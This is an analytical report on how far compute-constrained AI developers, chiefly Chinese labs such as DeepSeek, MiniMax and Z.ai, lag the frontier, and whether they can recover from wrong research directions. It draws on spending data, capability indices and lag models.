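# Whether AI developers with limited resources can reach the frontier and recover from wrong research directions

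## What AI developers need and what the frontier is

Companies that build large AI models differ widely in their resources, above all in computing power, or compute. In 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development. The gap in capability is much smaller than one might expect from the gap in spending. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had examined up to then, and put it about eight months behind the leading American models.

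This report covers two questions. The first is whether a constrained developer, one with a tenth of the leaders' compute or less, can ever build the most capable model. The second is whether a developer that has committed its money and people to a method that does not work can become competitive again. The second question applies to developers of every size, because rich companies can also choose the wrong method.

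### How developers build a model

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and large models have hundreds of billions of them. Training starts with pre-training, in which the model makes predictions on very large amounts of text and other data, and the training software adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. Post-training then prepares the model to reason, use tools such as a web browser, and behave acceptably.

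Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, is a growing part of post-training. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers rely on this technique to make reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024.

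A mixture-of-experts model saves compute by dividing its parameters into groups and using only a few groups for each piece of text. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus as 397B-A17B, which means it has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion at a time.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a more capable one. Epoch AI notes that the term originally meant training the smaller model on the larger one's full probability distribution over possible outputs. Most people now also use it for training on finished answers alone, which are normally all that a rival developer's customers receive.

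An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the parameters from a public website and ran the model on their own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service. Many developers of open-weight models are Chinese and many are constrained, but these groups only partly overlap. Alibaba, for instance, publishes most of its models but keeps the best ones closed.

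### Compute, data and talent

Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and they guess that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many. More compute lets a developer train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users.

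The operations run on specialised chips, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts into equivalents of one common type, Nvidia's H100. At the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million of these equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide (DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million), but the largest of the five probably had no more than about four times the compute of the smallest. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be well below the smallest of the five. The leaders' compute is also growing, with OpenAI's total up roughly seventeenfold in two years.

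Models learn from data. Pre-training uses mostly text and code. Post-training needs worked examples and, for reinforcement learning, large collections of tasks whose results a program can check. With better data, developers can train an equally capable model using less compute.

Talent determines how well a developer uses its other resources. Researchers invent methods, choose which experiments to run, and judge from small tests whether to try an idea at a larger scale. The richest companies have an advantage here too. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for local prices.

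A developer can make up for some missing compute by creating better methods and data, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models (distillation). Only its own methods and data can take it past the leaders, because copying and distillation bring it at most close to their current level, though catching up may make it easier to overtake them later. Epoch AI adds that a compute saving narrows the gap only if it helps the constrained developer more than it helps the leader. If a new method halves the compute that everyone needs, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold.

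### Where the compute goes

Epoch AI broke down the spending of three companies as follows, in millions of US dollars. The periods differ in length.

| | Anthropic, all of 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| All expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

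Anthropic's figures come from press reports of its projections late in the year and are somewhat speculative. The two Chinese companies' figures come from documents they had to publish when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

If the Chinese companies had spent at the same pace all year, their compute would have cost about $620 million in total, against Anthropic's $6.8 billion, a ratio of eleven to one. Their spending may well have risen during the year, which would make the true ratio somewhat lower. For research and training alone, the spending that matters most for building the next model, the ratio is about seven to one. It is smaller because the Chinese companies, especially Z.ai, spent so little on serving users, while Anthropic spent 40% of its compute money on this and OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and users.

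The gap is also measured against a leader whose spending keeps growing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, less than the two Chinese companies' combined annual rate of spending in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion.

Most research compute goes to work that precedes the final training run, which produces the released model. This work includes experiments at various sizes, generating artificial training data, rehearsing the final run, and training whole models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs accounted for 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. OpenAI's research compute budget was $5 billion in 2024. Z.ai's was $216 million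 and MiniMax's was $141 million, each over twelve months that ended in 2025.

Denain and Wu calculated a model's cost by dividing its FLOP by the number of operations a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly rent. The kind of chip they assumed can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training achieves a quarter of that and the chip rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs a little over $2 million.

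These shares are rough. Much of MiniMax's share depends on a video model whose training compute is unknown outside the company, and without the video models the share would fall to around 12%. The estimates also measure spending, not computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so experiments account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending. Still, the final runs at all three companies would have to cost more than twice the central estimate to make up half of the research budget.

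### The frontier and two ways to measure it

The frontier is the highest level of capability that any publicly released AI model has reached by a given date. A developer's lag is how long after the leader it reaches the same level. Measuring lag requires a scale that covers several years and many kinds of task, and no single benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a score) provides one. In the CAISI tests of spring 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97% of a set of high-school competition math problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved all of them. On PortBench, a non-public test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Benchmarks also stop separating the best models once those models score close to 100%.

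The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes the method, which depends on overlap between the sets of models tested on different benchmarks. If models A and B were tested on one benchmark, and B and C on another, a statistical fit can place A and C on the same scale even though they have no benchmark in common. The fit estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together. It relates the two with an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, which is steep in the middle and flat near 0% and 100%, where a score carries little information. The fit doesn't use dates or compute, but the estimated capabilities still rise over time in a nearly straight line.

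Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and a model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. In the September 2026 data, the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 151 on Epoch AI's index when it was released in April 2026. That was level with the best model in the world the previous August, but the frontier had since moved to 158.6, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* records that GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September. By November, the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the top places. Epoch AI changed the statistical model behind the index that month, so scores from before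 and after the change may not be exactly comparable.

The index has the same faults as its benchmarks. A highly specialised model may score low even if it is very good in its own field, and developers can tune their models to well-known tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index makes many developers with limited resources look closer to the frontier than they are.

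CAISI uses a different scale, which it fits with an approach from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for examinations. It treats AI models as students and single tasks as exam questions, and works out from the pattern of right and wrong answers how able each student is and how hard each question. In the simple variant that CAISI chose, the probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

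p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where θᵢ is the model's capability, δⱼ the task's difficulty, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI then converts capability into points, so that 200 points more mean about three times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has 999. On a task that the DeepSeek model solves every second time, one would expect Opus 4.6 to succeed in about three attempts out of four, and GPT-5.5, with 1,260 points, in more than nine out of ten.

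CAISI gives equal weight to each field it tests, such as mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and includes tests that developers cannot have seen. The drawback is that its single score roughly averages a model's abilities across these fields, which hides uneven skills. The two scales use partly different tests but place some important models similarly, which is reassuring. Both put DeepSeek V4 Pro close to GPT-5 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 close to GPT-5.2.

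### Why the two questions meet

A research direction is a choice of method, architecture, hardware or training recipe to which a developer commits people and compute. Small tests do not always show whether a direction will work at full size, and every test uses budget that is also needed for the final run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about 15 times as much as MiniMax on final training runs and about 40 times as much on all other research. Compared with Z.ai, the ratios are about 18 and 24. These ratios are as uncertain as the shares used to calculate them, and OpenAI's figures are from an earlier year. But they suggest that a developer with limited resources falls further behind in the number of ideas it can try than in the size of the final model it can train.

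A more favourable reading is that a follower can learn from the leaders which ideas work, skip many of the experiments, and put a larger share of its compute into final runs. MiniMax's share fits this reading but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu rightly decline to draw a conclusion from three companies. Followers can learn this way only while someone is ahead of them, so a developer that wants to overtake the leaders has to find out for itself which research directions are wrong.

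Large developers face a similar problem. They can afford more attempts, but each failed run at full size costs them far more. Epoch AI suspects that this may lead them to keep to proven methods, while constrained developers try riskier ones that would save much compute if they worked. A failed attempt may only delay the developer, or it may use up the money and time needed for a second attempt.

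## The difference between delay and failure

Whether a developer has failed or is merely late depends on its goal. It may want to reach a fixed level of capability, such as reliably completing an hour's worth of programming work. It may want to stay within a tolerable distance of a moving frontier. Or it may want to be the first to reach some level. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, matched the best model of eight months earlier. If Moonshot was aiming for that level, it succeeded, but late. If it wanted to keep up with the frontier, its success depends on whether its customers can accept an eight-month lag. If it wanted to be first, it failed permanently, because another developer had already reached that level.

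### How a compute gap becomes a lag

A simple model shows how long a delay to expect. Suppose that capability depends only on effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. The leader has *r* times as much compute as the follower, and the follower uses its compute *e* times as efficiently. The leader's effective compute is then *r*/*e* times the follower's. If both grow by a factor *G* each year, the follower reaches any given level later than the leader by

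lag in years = ln(*r*/*e*) / ln(*G*).

This example assumes that each year compute grows fivefold and methods become three times as efficient, so *G* is 15. The first number is Epoch AI's 2025 figure for the growth of the leaders' training runs, and the second is at the low end of published estimates. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods is about 10 months behind. If its methods are three times as efficient as the leader's, it is about 5 months behind. With a hundredth of the compute and equally good methods, it would be only about 20 months behind, because the lag depends on the logarithm of the deficit.

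This follower reaches every fixed goal but always stays equally far behind the leader. It would have to be more than ten times as efficient as the leader to get ahead. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a tenfold gap several times smaller but probably doesn't close it.

The lag grows if the follower's effective compute grows more slowly than the leader's. If the follower again starts with a tenfold deficit and *e* = 1, but its compute only doubles each year, its effective compute grows sixfold a year and reaches the leader's present level after about 1.3 years. In two years, the leader will have 225 times its present effective compute, and the follower will reach that level about 2.3 years after the leader does. Each year of the leader's progress adds six months to the lag. If the follower's compute doesn't grow at all and only its methods improve, by 3× a year, it reaches the 225-fold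 level about five years after the leader. Such a developer still reaches fixed goals, but it falls further behind the leader each year.

A follower can also grow faster than the leader. If the leader slowed to 6× a year and the follower continued at 15×, the follower would close a tenfold gap in two and a half years. There is some reason to expect followers to grow faster. Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and using its results. A developer that needs less than $30 million worth of chips can rent them almost at once, while one that wants tens of billions of dollars' worth has to wait two or three years for very large data centres and power plants. But a slowdown that affects everyone lengthens the lag. If both grow at 6× a year instead of 15×, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is 15 months behind instead of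 10.

### How much the answer depends on progress in methods

Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3× to 60× a year, as Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*. The table shows lags in months for a follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's compute and has equally good methods. The leader's compute grows fivefold a year throughout. In each cell, the first number is the lag in reaching the leader's current level, and the second is the lag in reaching the level the leader will have in two years.

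| Yearly gain from methods | Follower's compute grows 5× | Follower's compute grows 2× | Follower's compute stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 10, 10 | 15, 28 | 25, 60 |
| 10× | 7, 7 | 9, 17 | 12, 29 |
| 60× | 5, 5 | 6, 10 | 7, 16 |

Fast progress in methods helps followers a great deal if they get the same methods as the leader. If methods improve 60× a year, even a developer with constant compute reaches today's frontier in seven months.

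The middle row is the most plausible. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, collects three estimates of about 3× to 4×. The 60× comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works. It measures how quickly the compute needed for a given benchmark score falls. The 60× figure is a weighted average over many score levels; the median is 16×, and the article's forecast for the following year is about 20×. A commenter on the article thinks that 60× is too high but 3× too low, because estimates based on pre-training leave out distillation and post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates about 9× for the models with the most efficient methods (range 3× to 40×). In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho estimates 10×, with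 an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. He also admits that one of his earlier estimates assumed equally good methods at all companies, and that without this assumption the true rate could be up to nine times slower.

The high estimates describe how fast the compute needed to reach an existing level of performance falls. Better methods may contribute less to advances at the frontier. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, attribute those advances mainly to more training compute and find that better methods have their largest effects below the frontier. A developer with little compute may therefore reach existing levels quickly but still have little chance of setting a new one.

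### Looking back and looking ahead

When people say a developer is "six months behind", they usually mean that the leader had the follower's present capability six months ago. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) defines "calendar lag" this way. Another measure is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two numbers are the same if both developers grow at the same rate. If the leader grows 15× a year and the follower 6×, a tenfold deficit is a lag of 10 months by the first measure and 15 months by the second.

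In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated the lag of Moonshot's Kimi K3 both backward and forward in time. The backward estimate, made in July 2026, placed it four to five months behind the frontier. The forward estimate projected that Chinese models would reach the estimated score of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 11 months after that model's release, or just under nine months based on Moonshot's trend alone. These forecasts rest on few models and an unofficial score for Mythos Preview, but they show how a developer can look closer to the frontier than it is.

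The formula also assumes that the follower's growth doesn't depend on the size of the gap. *Agreements Have a Clock* instead models knowledge as flowing from the leader to the follower and closing a fixed fraction of the gap each month, so the follower learns more when the gap is wider. If the leader's own research is faster by a constant amount, the gap stops widening once the monthly flow of knowledge equals that amount. The follower then stays a constant distance behind even though its own research is slower, but it can't overtake the leader, because the flow ends when the gap closes.

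Neither model captures sudden changes. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* describes the gap between open and closed models as moving in cycles. A leading developer jumps ahead by finding something new, such as reasoning, then the others work out how it was done and close the gap. Smooth formulas describe the average over such cycles, so they are a poor guide to whether a developer is catching up in a particular quarter.

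### What happens when compute grows more slowly

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a developer whose compute grows slowly may also improve its methods slowly. The discussion so far has assumed that methods improve at a given rate regardless of compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes the effect of compute on methods in its forecast. It measures capability by the 50% time horizon, a metric from METR, an American organisation that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. Between 2019 and 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months.

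Their model has two equations:

*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) *E*^λ

The time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of methods *A*. In the second equation, which describes research, progress in methods depends on *E*, the compute for experiments. The number λ sets how strongly more experiments speed up progress, and β sets how much harder improvements become to find once researchers have made the easy ones. To keep methods improving by the same percentage every year, a developer must therefore keep increasing its compute for experiments. After a transition of some months, the growth rate of *A* is λ/β times the growth rate of *E*.

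Whitfill and colleagues combine this with the observation that the time horizon and OpenAI's total research compute both grew exponentially. If training and experiments each keep the same share of total compute, the growth rate of the time horizon must be proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving one halves the other. A developer with constant compute still makes progress in this model, but by a smaller percentage each year.

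They checked one prediction on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use the same methods but differ in compute, so the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families. Across about four orders of magnitude, a common slope explains 91% of the variation, or 95% after correcting for differences in how much data the models had for their size. The estimated slope of about 0.45 means that ten times the compute makes the horizon almost three times as long. This support is modest because there are only two families, many of the horizons are inferred from other benchmarks, and the line flattens somewhat at the top.

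The forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans, as the press reported them in September 2025. Under these plans, compute grows at about its historical pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A model with a 50% time horizon of one month then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If the model has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for harder goals because developers reach the easier ones before the slowdown begins. If the flattening in the data is real, the delays get longer, and a one-week horizon at 50% reliability would come seven years late instead of two.

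The forecast is about a leading developer, but its equations also apply to followers. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute progresses at the same rate as the leader if its compute grows equally fast. However, if it has to discover every method by itself, it will also have worse methods. Whitfill and colleagues borrow a value of 0.95 for λ/β from an estimate for OpenAI. With this value, running a tenth as many experiments makes the follower's methods about nine times less efficient, which increases its deficit in effective compute from tenfold to about ninetyfold. At *G* = 15, the lag is then 20 months, compared with 10 months from the compute gap alone. Epoch AI puts the average lag of Chinese models since 2023 at only seven months, which suggests that good methods spread between developers.

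The model leaves out researchers, but this makes little difference to the result. When Whitfill and colleagues added them to the equations, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%. The model also leaves out AI systems that do research. If these became good enough to replace experiments with better ideas, the model's central result would no longer hold.

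The assumption of constant growth has held up less well. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post about METR's 2026 update, reports that time horizons were growing about 10× a year, compared with about 3× before 2024. It predicts slower growth once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. If that is right, a new way of using compute can speed up progress for several years even if compute grows no faster, and the proportional rule holds only over longer periods.

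Another model, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), contradicts the rule itself. In this model, the pace of progress depends on how much research compute a developer has, and quadrupling it doubles the pace. A developer with a tenth of the compute would then progress about a third as fast as a leader at the same level. It would fall further behind even if its compute grew as fast as the leader's, but its progress wouldn't fade if its compute stopped growing. The square-root relationship is an assumption, whereas Whitfill and colleagues have at least some data behind theirs. Neither has been tested directly on developers with different amounts of compute.

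### Catching up by one measure and falling behind by another

A follower whose lag grows every year may still become almost as good as the leader, because lag measures time, and capability may change very little in that time. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) makes this argument about "meek" models, whose developers have a small, fixed budget. In the paper's calculation, a meek developer and a frontier developer both start with $1,000. Each year, better hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better methods make that computation 2.8 times as effective. The frontier developer also increases its spending about 3.6-fold a year.

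They measure capability by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text:

*L* = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here *C* is effective compute, and 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. With the paper's numbers, the gap between the two developers' losses peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, then shrinks to about 0.09 after ten years and about 0.01 after twenty as both approach this floor. The meek developer still needs 19 years to reach the loss that the frontier developer reached in ten. This lag never stops growing, but eventually it hardly matters for predicting text.

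The evidence for convergence is mixed. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models overall with the best low-priced models, scores on a common test of knowledge and reasoning had converged. When they sorted models by size instead, the gap was constant or widening, and they call these data inconclusive. The cheap models in the first comparison also don't necessarily come from developers with limited resources, since a rich company can train a small model and sell it cheaply.

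A year later the three researchers and two colleagues qualified the argument. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, showed that convergence depends on how one measures capability. They call a measure *P* meek if the difference

*P*(*b*^*t* *C*₀) − *P*(*a*^*t* *C*₀)

goes to zero over time for any two growth factors *b* > *a* > 1 and any starting compute *C*₀. All other measures are "mighty", provided that more compute never makes them worse. A measure with an upper limit is always meek, because both developers approach the same limit. One without an upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*, assuming that its growth is regular enough. Few useful measures grow that slowly, since squaring the compute adds the same small amount to log log *C* every time.

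The same improvement in ability can look small when measured by success rate and large when measured by task length. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 2% of the steps of a task, and a better model in 1%. On a ten-step task, their success rates are 82% and 90%, and further improvements can add at most ten points. But the longest task they can complete half the time grows from about 34 steps to about 69, and it doubles again whenever the error rate halves.

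Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with stylised METR trends. A frontier developer and a meek developer both start at GPT-4's level in March 2023, and the meek one then follows the same path at 55% of the speed. After four years, the frontier model completes 89% of one-hour tasks and the meek model 56%. After ten years, both complete nearly all of them (the meek model 97%). Between year four and year ten, the frontier model's time horizon grows from about 8 times the meek model's to about 200 times. These figures are not forecasts, and real time horizons have since grown faster than this trend.

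The success rate is probably the right measure for a hospital that needs a model to summarise records accurately, and the time horizon for someone who wants a model to run a year-long research project. A late developer can serve the hospital well. Neither measure describes a contest with one winner. If a government gives its whole contract to the best model, as in an example by Fogelson and colleagues, a tiny advantage is enough to win, and convergence doesn't help the runner-up.

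The weakest assumption in the argument is that poor developers receive all improvements in hardware and methods as quickly as rich ones. Fogelson and colleagues concede that leaders may keep some methods secret, which would slow the others down, but argue that poor developers still converge with the leaders in the long run as long as shared progress doesn't stop entirely. But a developer with a fixed budget can't produce steady progress by itself. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that researchers need compute to develop and test new methods, and in the equations of Whitfill and colleagues, progress in methods fades when compute for experiments stays constant. A poor developer catches up only because others keep doing research and their results reach it. Mertens and colleagues offer some reassurance, since they find that company-specific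 methods contribute only modestly at the frontier.

The budget in these papers is also much more restrictive than the Chinese companies' budgets. MiniMax and Z.ai spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and their budgets can grow. If a developer's effective compute grows as fast as the leader's, the ratio between their time horizons stays constant. With the slope that Whitfill and colleagues found, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute has a time horizon about a third as long.

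### What turns a delay into a failure

In the lag formula, a follower whose effective compute keeps growing reaches every fixed level eventually. Real developers can stop short of it.

One reason is that a method can have a ceiling, so that its results level off below the goal however much compute the developer adds. A method that merely scales badly can have nearly the same effect. Before transformers, the design behind most current language models, many researchers used an older design called the LSTM. In experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), LSTMs needed 6.3 times as much compute as a modern transformer for the same result at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as much at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If a developer stayed with LSTMs, its efficiency *e* would get worse with every increase in scale. If it had enough money left, it could still recover by switching to transformers,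 and the mistake would only have delayed it.

A developer can also have the right method but too little compute to benefit from it. The same paper suggests that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale. If this continues, followers will gain less from new methods than leaders do, and a tenfold compute deficit will put them further behind than the formula implies.

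Money can run out before the developer reaches its goal. The follower whose compute doubles each year, with methods improving 3× a year, needs 15 months to reach today's frontier and more than four years to reach the level the leader will have in two years. Two years of funding would cover only the first goal. Investors also have several chances to stop along the way. Epoch AI expects them to pay for one increase in scale at a time and check the returns before paying for the next. Developers with low revenue are less able to continue if investors stop. In a report of October 2026, Wu and Ho of Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. MiniMax's expenses in the first nine months of 2025 were about six times its revenue.

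A rival's success can also make a goal unreachable. It always does if the goal was to be first, and it can for other goals if the rival takes the customers who would have funded the next attempt. The rival may also use its better models to speed up its own research.

Finally, a new rule can stop a developer that has fallen behind from catching up. Barnett describes a possible international agreement under which states would prohibit training runs above a certain amount of compute, monitor large groups of AI chips and restrict research that makes AI more capable in general. At first, a developer might continue below the limit by using more efficient methods, but the agreement would restrict research into such methods, and states would lower the limit if dangerous models could be trained with less compute. Because companies could go on using existing models, the leader would keep what it had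 already built, while a follower ten months behind might never be allowed to build the same thing.

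## How far behind the leaders constrained developers are

Estimates of the lag in 2026 range from a few weeks to ten months. Almost all compare Chinese developers with American ones, or open-weight models with closed ones, so they only roughly indicate how far behind constrained developers are. The estimates differ mainly because the testers chose different tasks and converted scores into months differently.

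### Lags and gaps on Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI compared Chinese and American models on its capabilities index from 2023 to December 2025. On average, the Chinese models reached a given level seven months after the American ones. The lag ranged from four to 14 months, and no Chinese model ever held the top place. The lag varies partly because it grows every day until a follower releases a better model, then drops at once.

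Open-weight models look closer to the frontier. In October 2025 Epoch AI put them about three months behind the best closed models. For the period since January 2026, it gives an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points. These two figures seem inconsistent, because the frontier has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year, and at that rate 8 points should take between six and seven months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, Epoch AI's own example of such a gap, came out eight and a half months apart.

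The numbers can differ because the frontier rises in jumps. The leading score stayed at about 150 from August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, until November, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro with 153.5. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with 151.6. Its lag is eight months counting from GPT-5, which it slightly surpassed, and five months counting from Gemini 3 Pro, the first model to score higher than Kimi K2.6. On the day Kimi K2.6 came out, the best closed model was 6 points ahead. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap widened to nearly 8 points while the lag grew by only three days.

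The lag in time depends on when the leaders passed the follower's level, while the gap in score includes everything they have gained since. Both measures are imprecise. Epoch AI's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 covers scores from 148 to 159, a range that includes both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro on different sets of tests

CAISI published its results for DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. It fitted its capability scale to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then drew one trend line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese ones. The Chinese line runs about eight months behind. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

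GPT-5.5, released one day before V4 Pro, is 460 points ahead of it on this scale. Every 200 points slightly more than triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On tasks that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro should succeed in about 7% of attempts.

The lag is much shorter on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its technical report. On these, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. In its summary, DeepSeek more cautiously put the model three to six months behind the frontier, according to aicentral's *A week of new models*.

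CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, to make sure that it was running the model correctly. V4 Pro took nine of the tests:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
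| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (competition maths) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (competition maths) | 96% | 94% | 99% |

DeepSeek's report doesn't include the first three tests. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 percentage points on these but was slightly ahead on average on the other six. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is based on the whole set, including public tests, so the lag on the first three alone would probably be longer.

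One explanation is that DeepSeek tuned its model to well-known tests. Another, which could also be true, is that the first three tests are harder. GPT-5.5 scored below 80% on all of them, which leaves room for differences, while all three models scored above 90% in mathematics.

CAISI had found a similar pattern in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 89.3% and GPT-5 89.8%. On Cybench, which tests models on cybersecurity exercises using tools, Kimi scored 40% and GPT-5 74%. Anthropic's Opus 4, then more than five months old, scored 47%. Opus 4 also did better at repairing software, scoring 67% to Kimi's 56%.

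### Whether to trust the American figures

Some critics doubt that CAISI, an American government agency, can judge Chinese models fairly. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda. In *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a commenter suggests that the largest gaps may arise because V4 Pro is well tuned to public tests and weaker on unseen tasks, or because American models do best on tests that only the American government can run. The commenter adds that an evaluator can bias the result by overlooking more set-up faults for some models than for others.

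The results give this suspicion only limited support. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 percentage points on ARC-AGI-2, which comes from the ARC Prize Foundation rather than the government, and by 34 points on PortBench, which CAISI developed itself. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* describes a similar result from Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. This would also partly explain why CAISI puts the gap at eight months and Epoch AI at four.

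The weighting is a more serious difficulty. CAISI weights its five fields equally and divides each field's weight among its tests. Only one of V4 Pro's nine tests covers cybersecurity and only one covers abstract reasoning, so each of those counts for a fifth of the total, while each mathematics test counts for a fifteenth. The three tests with the largest gaps make up half the total weight. Equal weights for the fields are reasonable, but a buyer who needs a model for science or mathematics would find V4 Pro much less than eight months behind the frontier. And nobody outside CAISI can repeat the PortBench test, because its tasks are secret.

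### Cybersecurity

The UK AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were catching up in cybersecurity. Open-weight models from January to September 2025 trailed frontier closed models by six to ten months in its internal tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, trailed by four to seven months.

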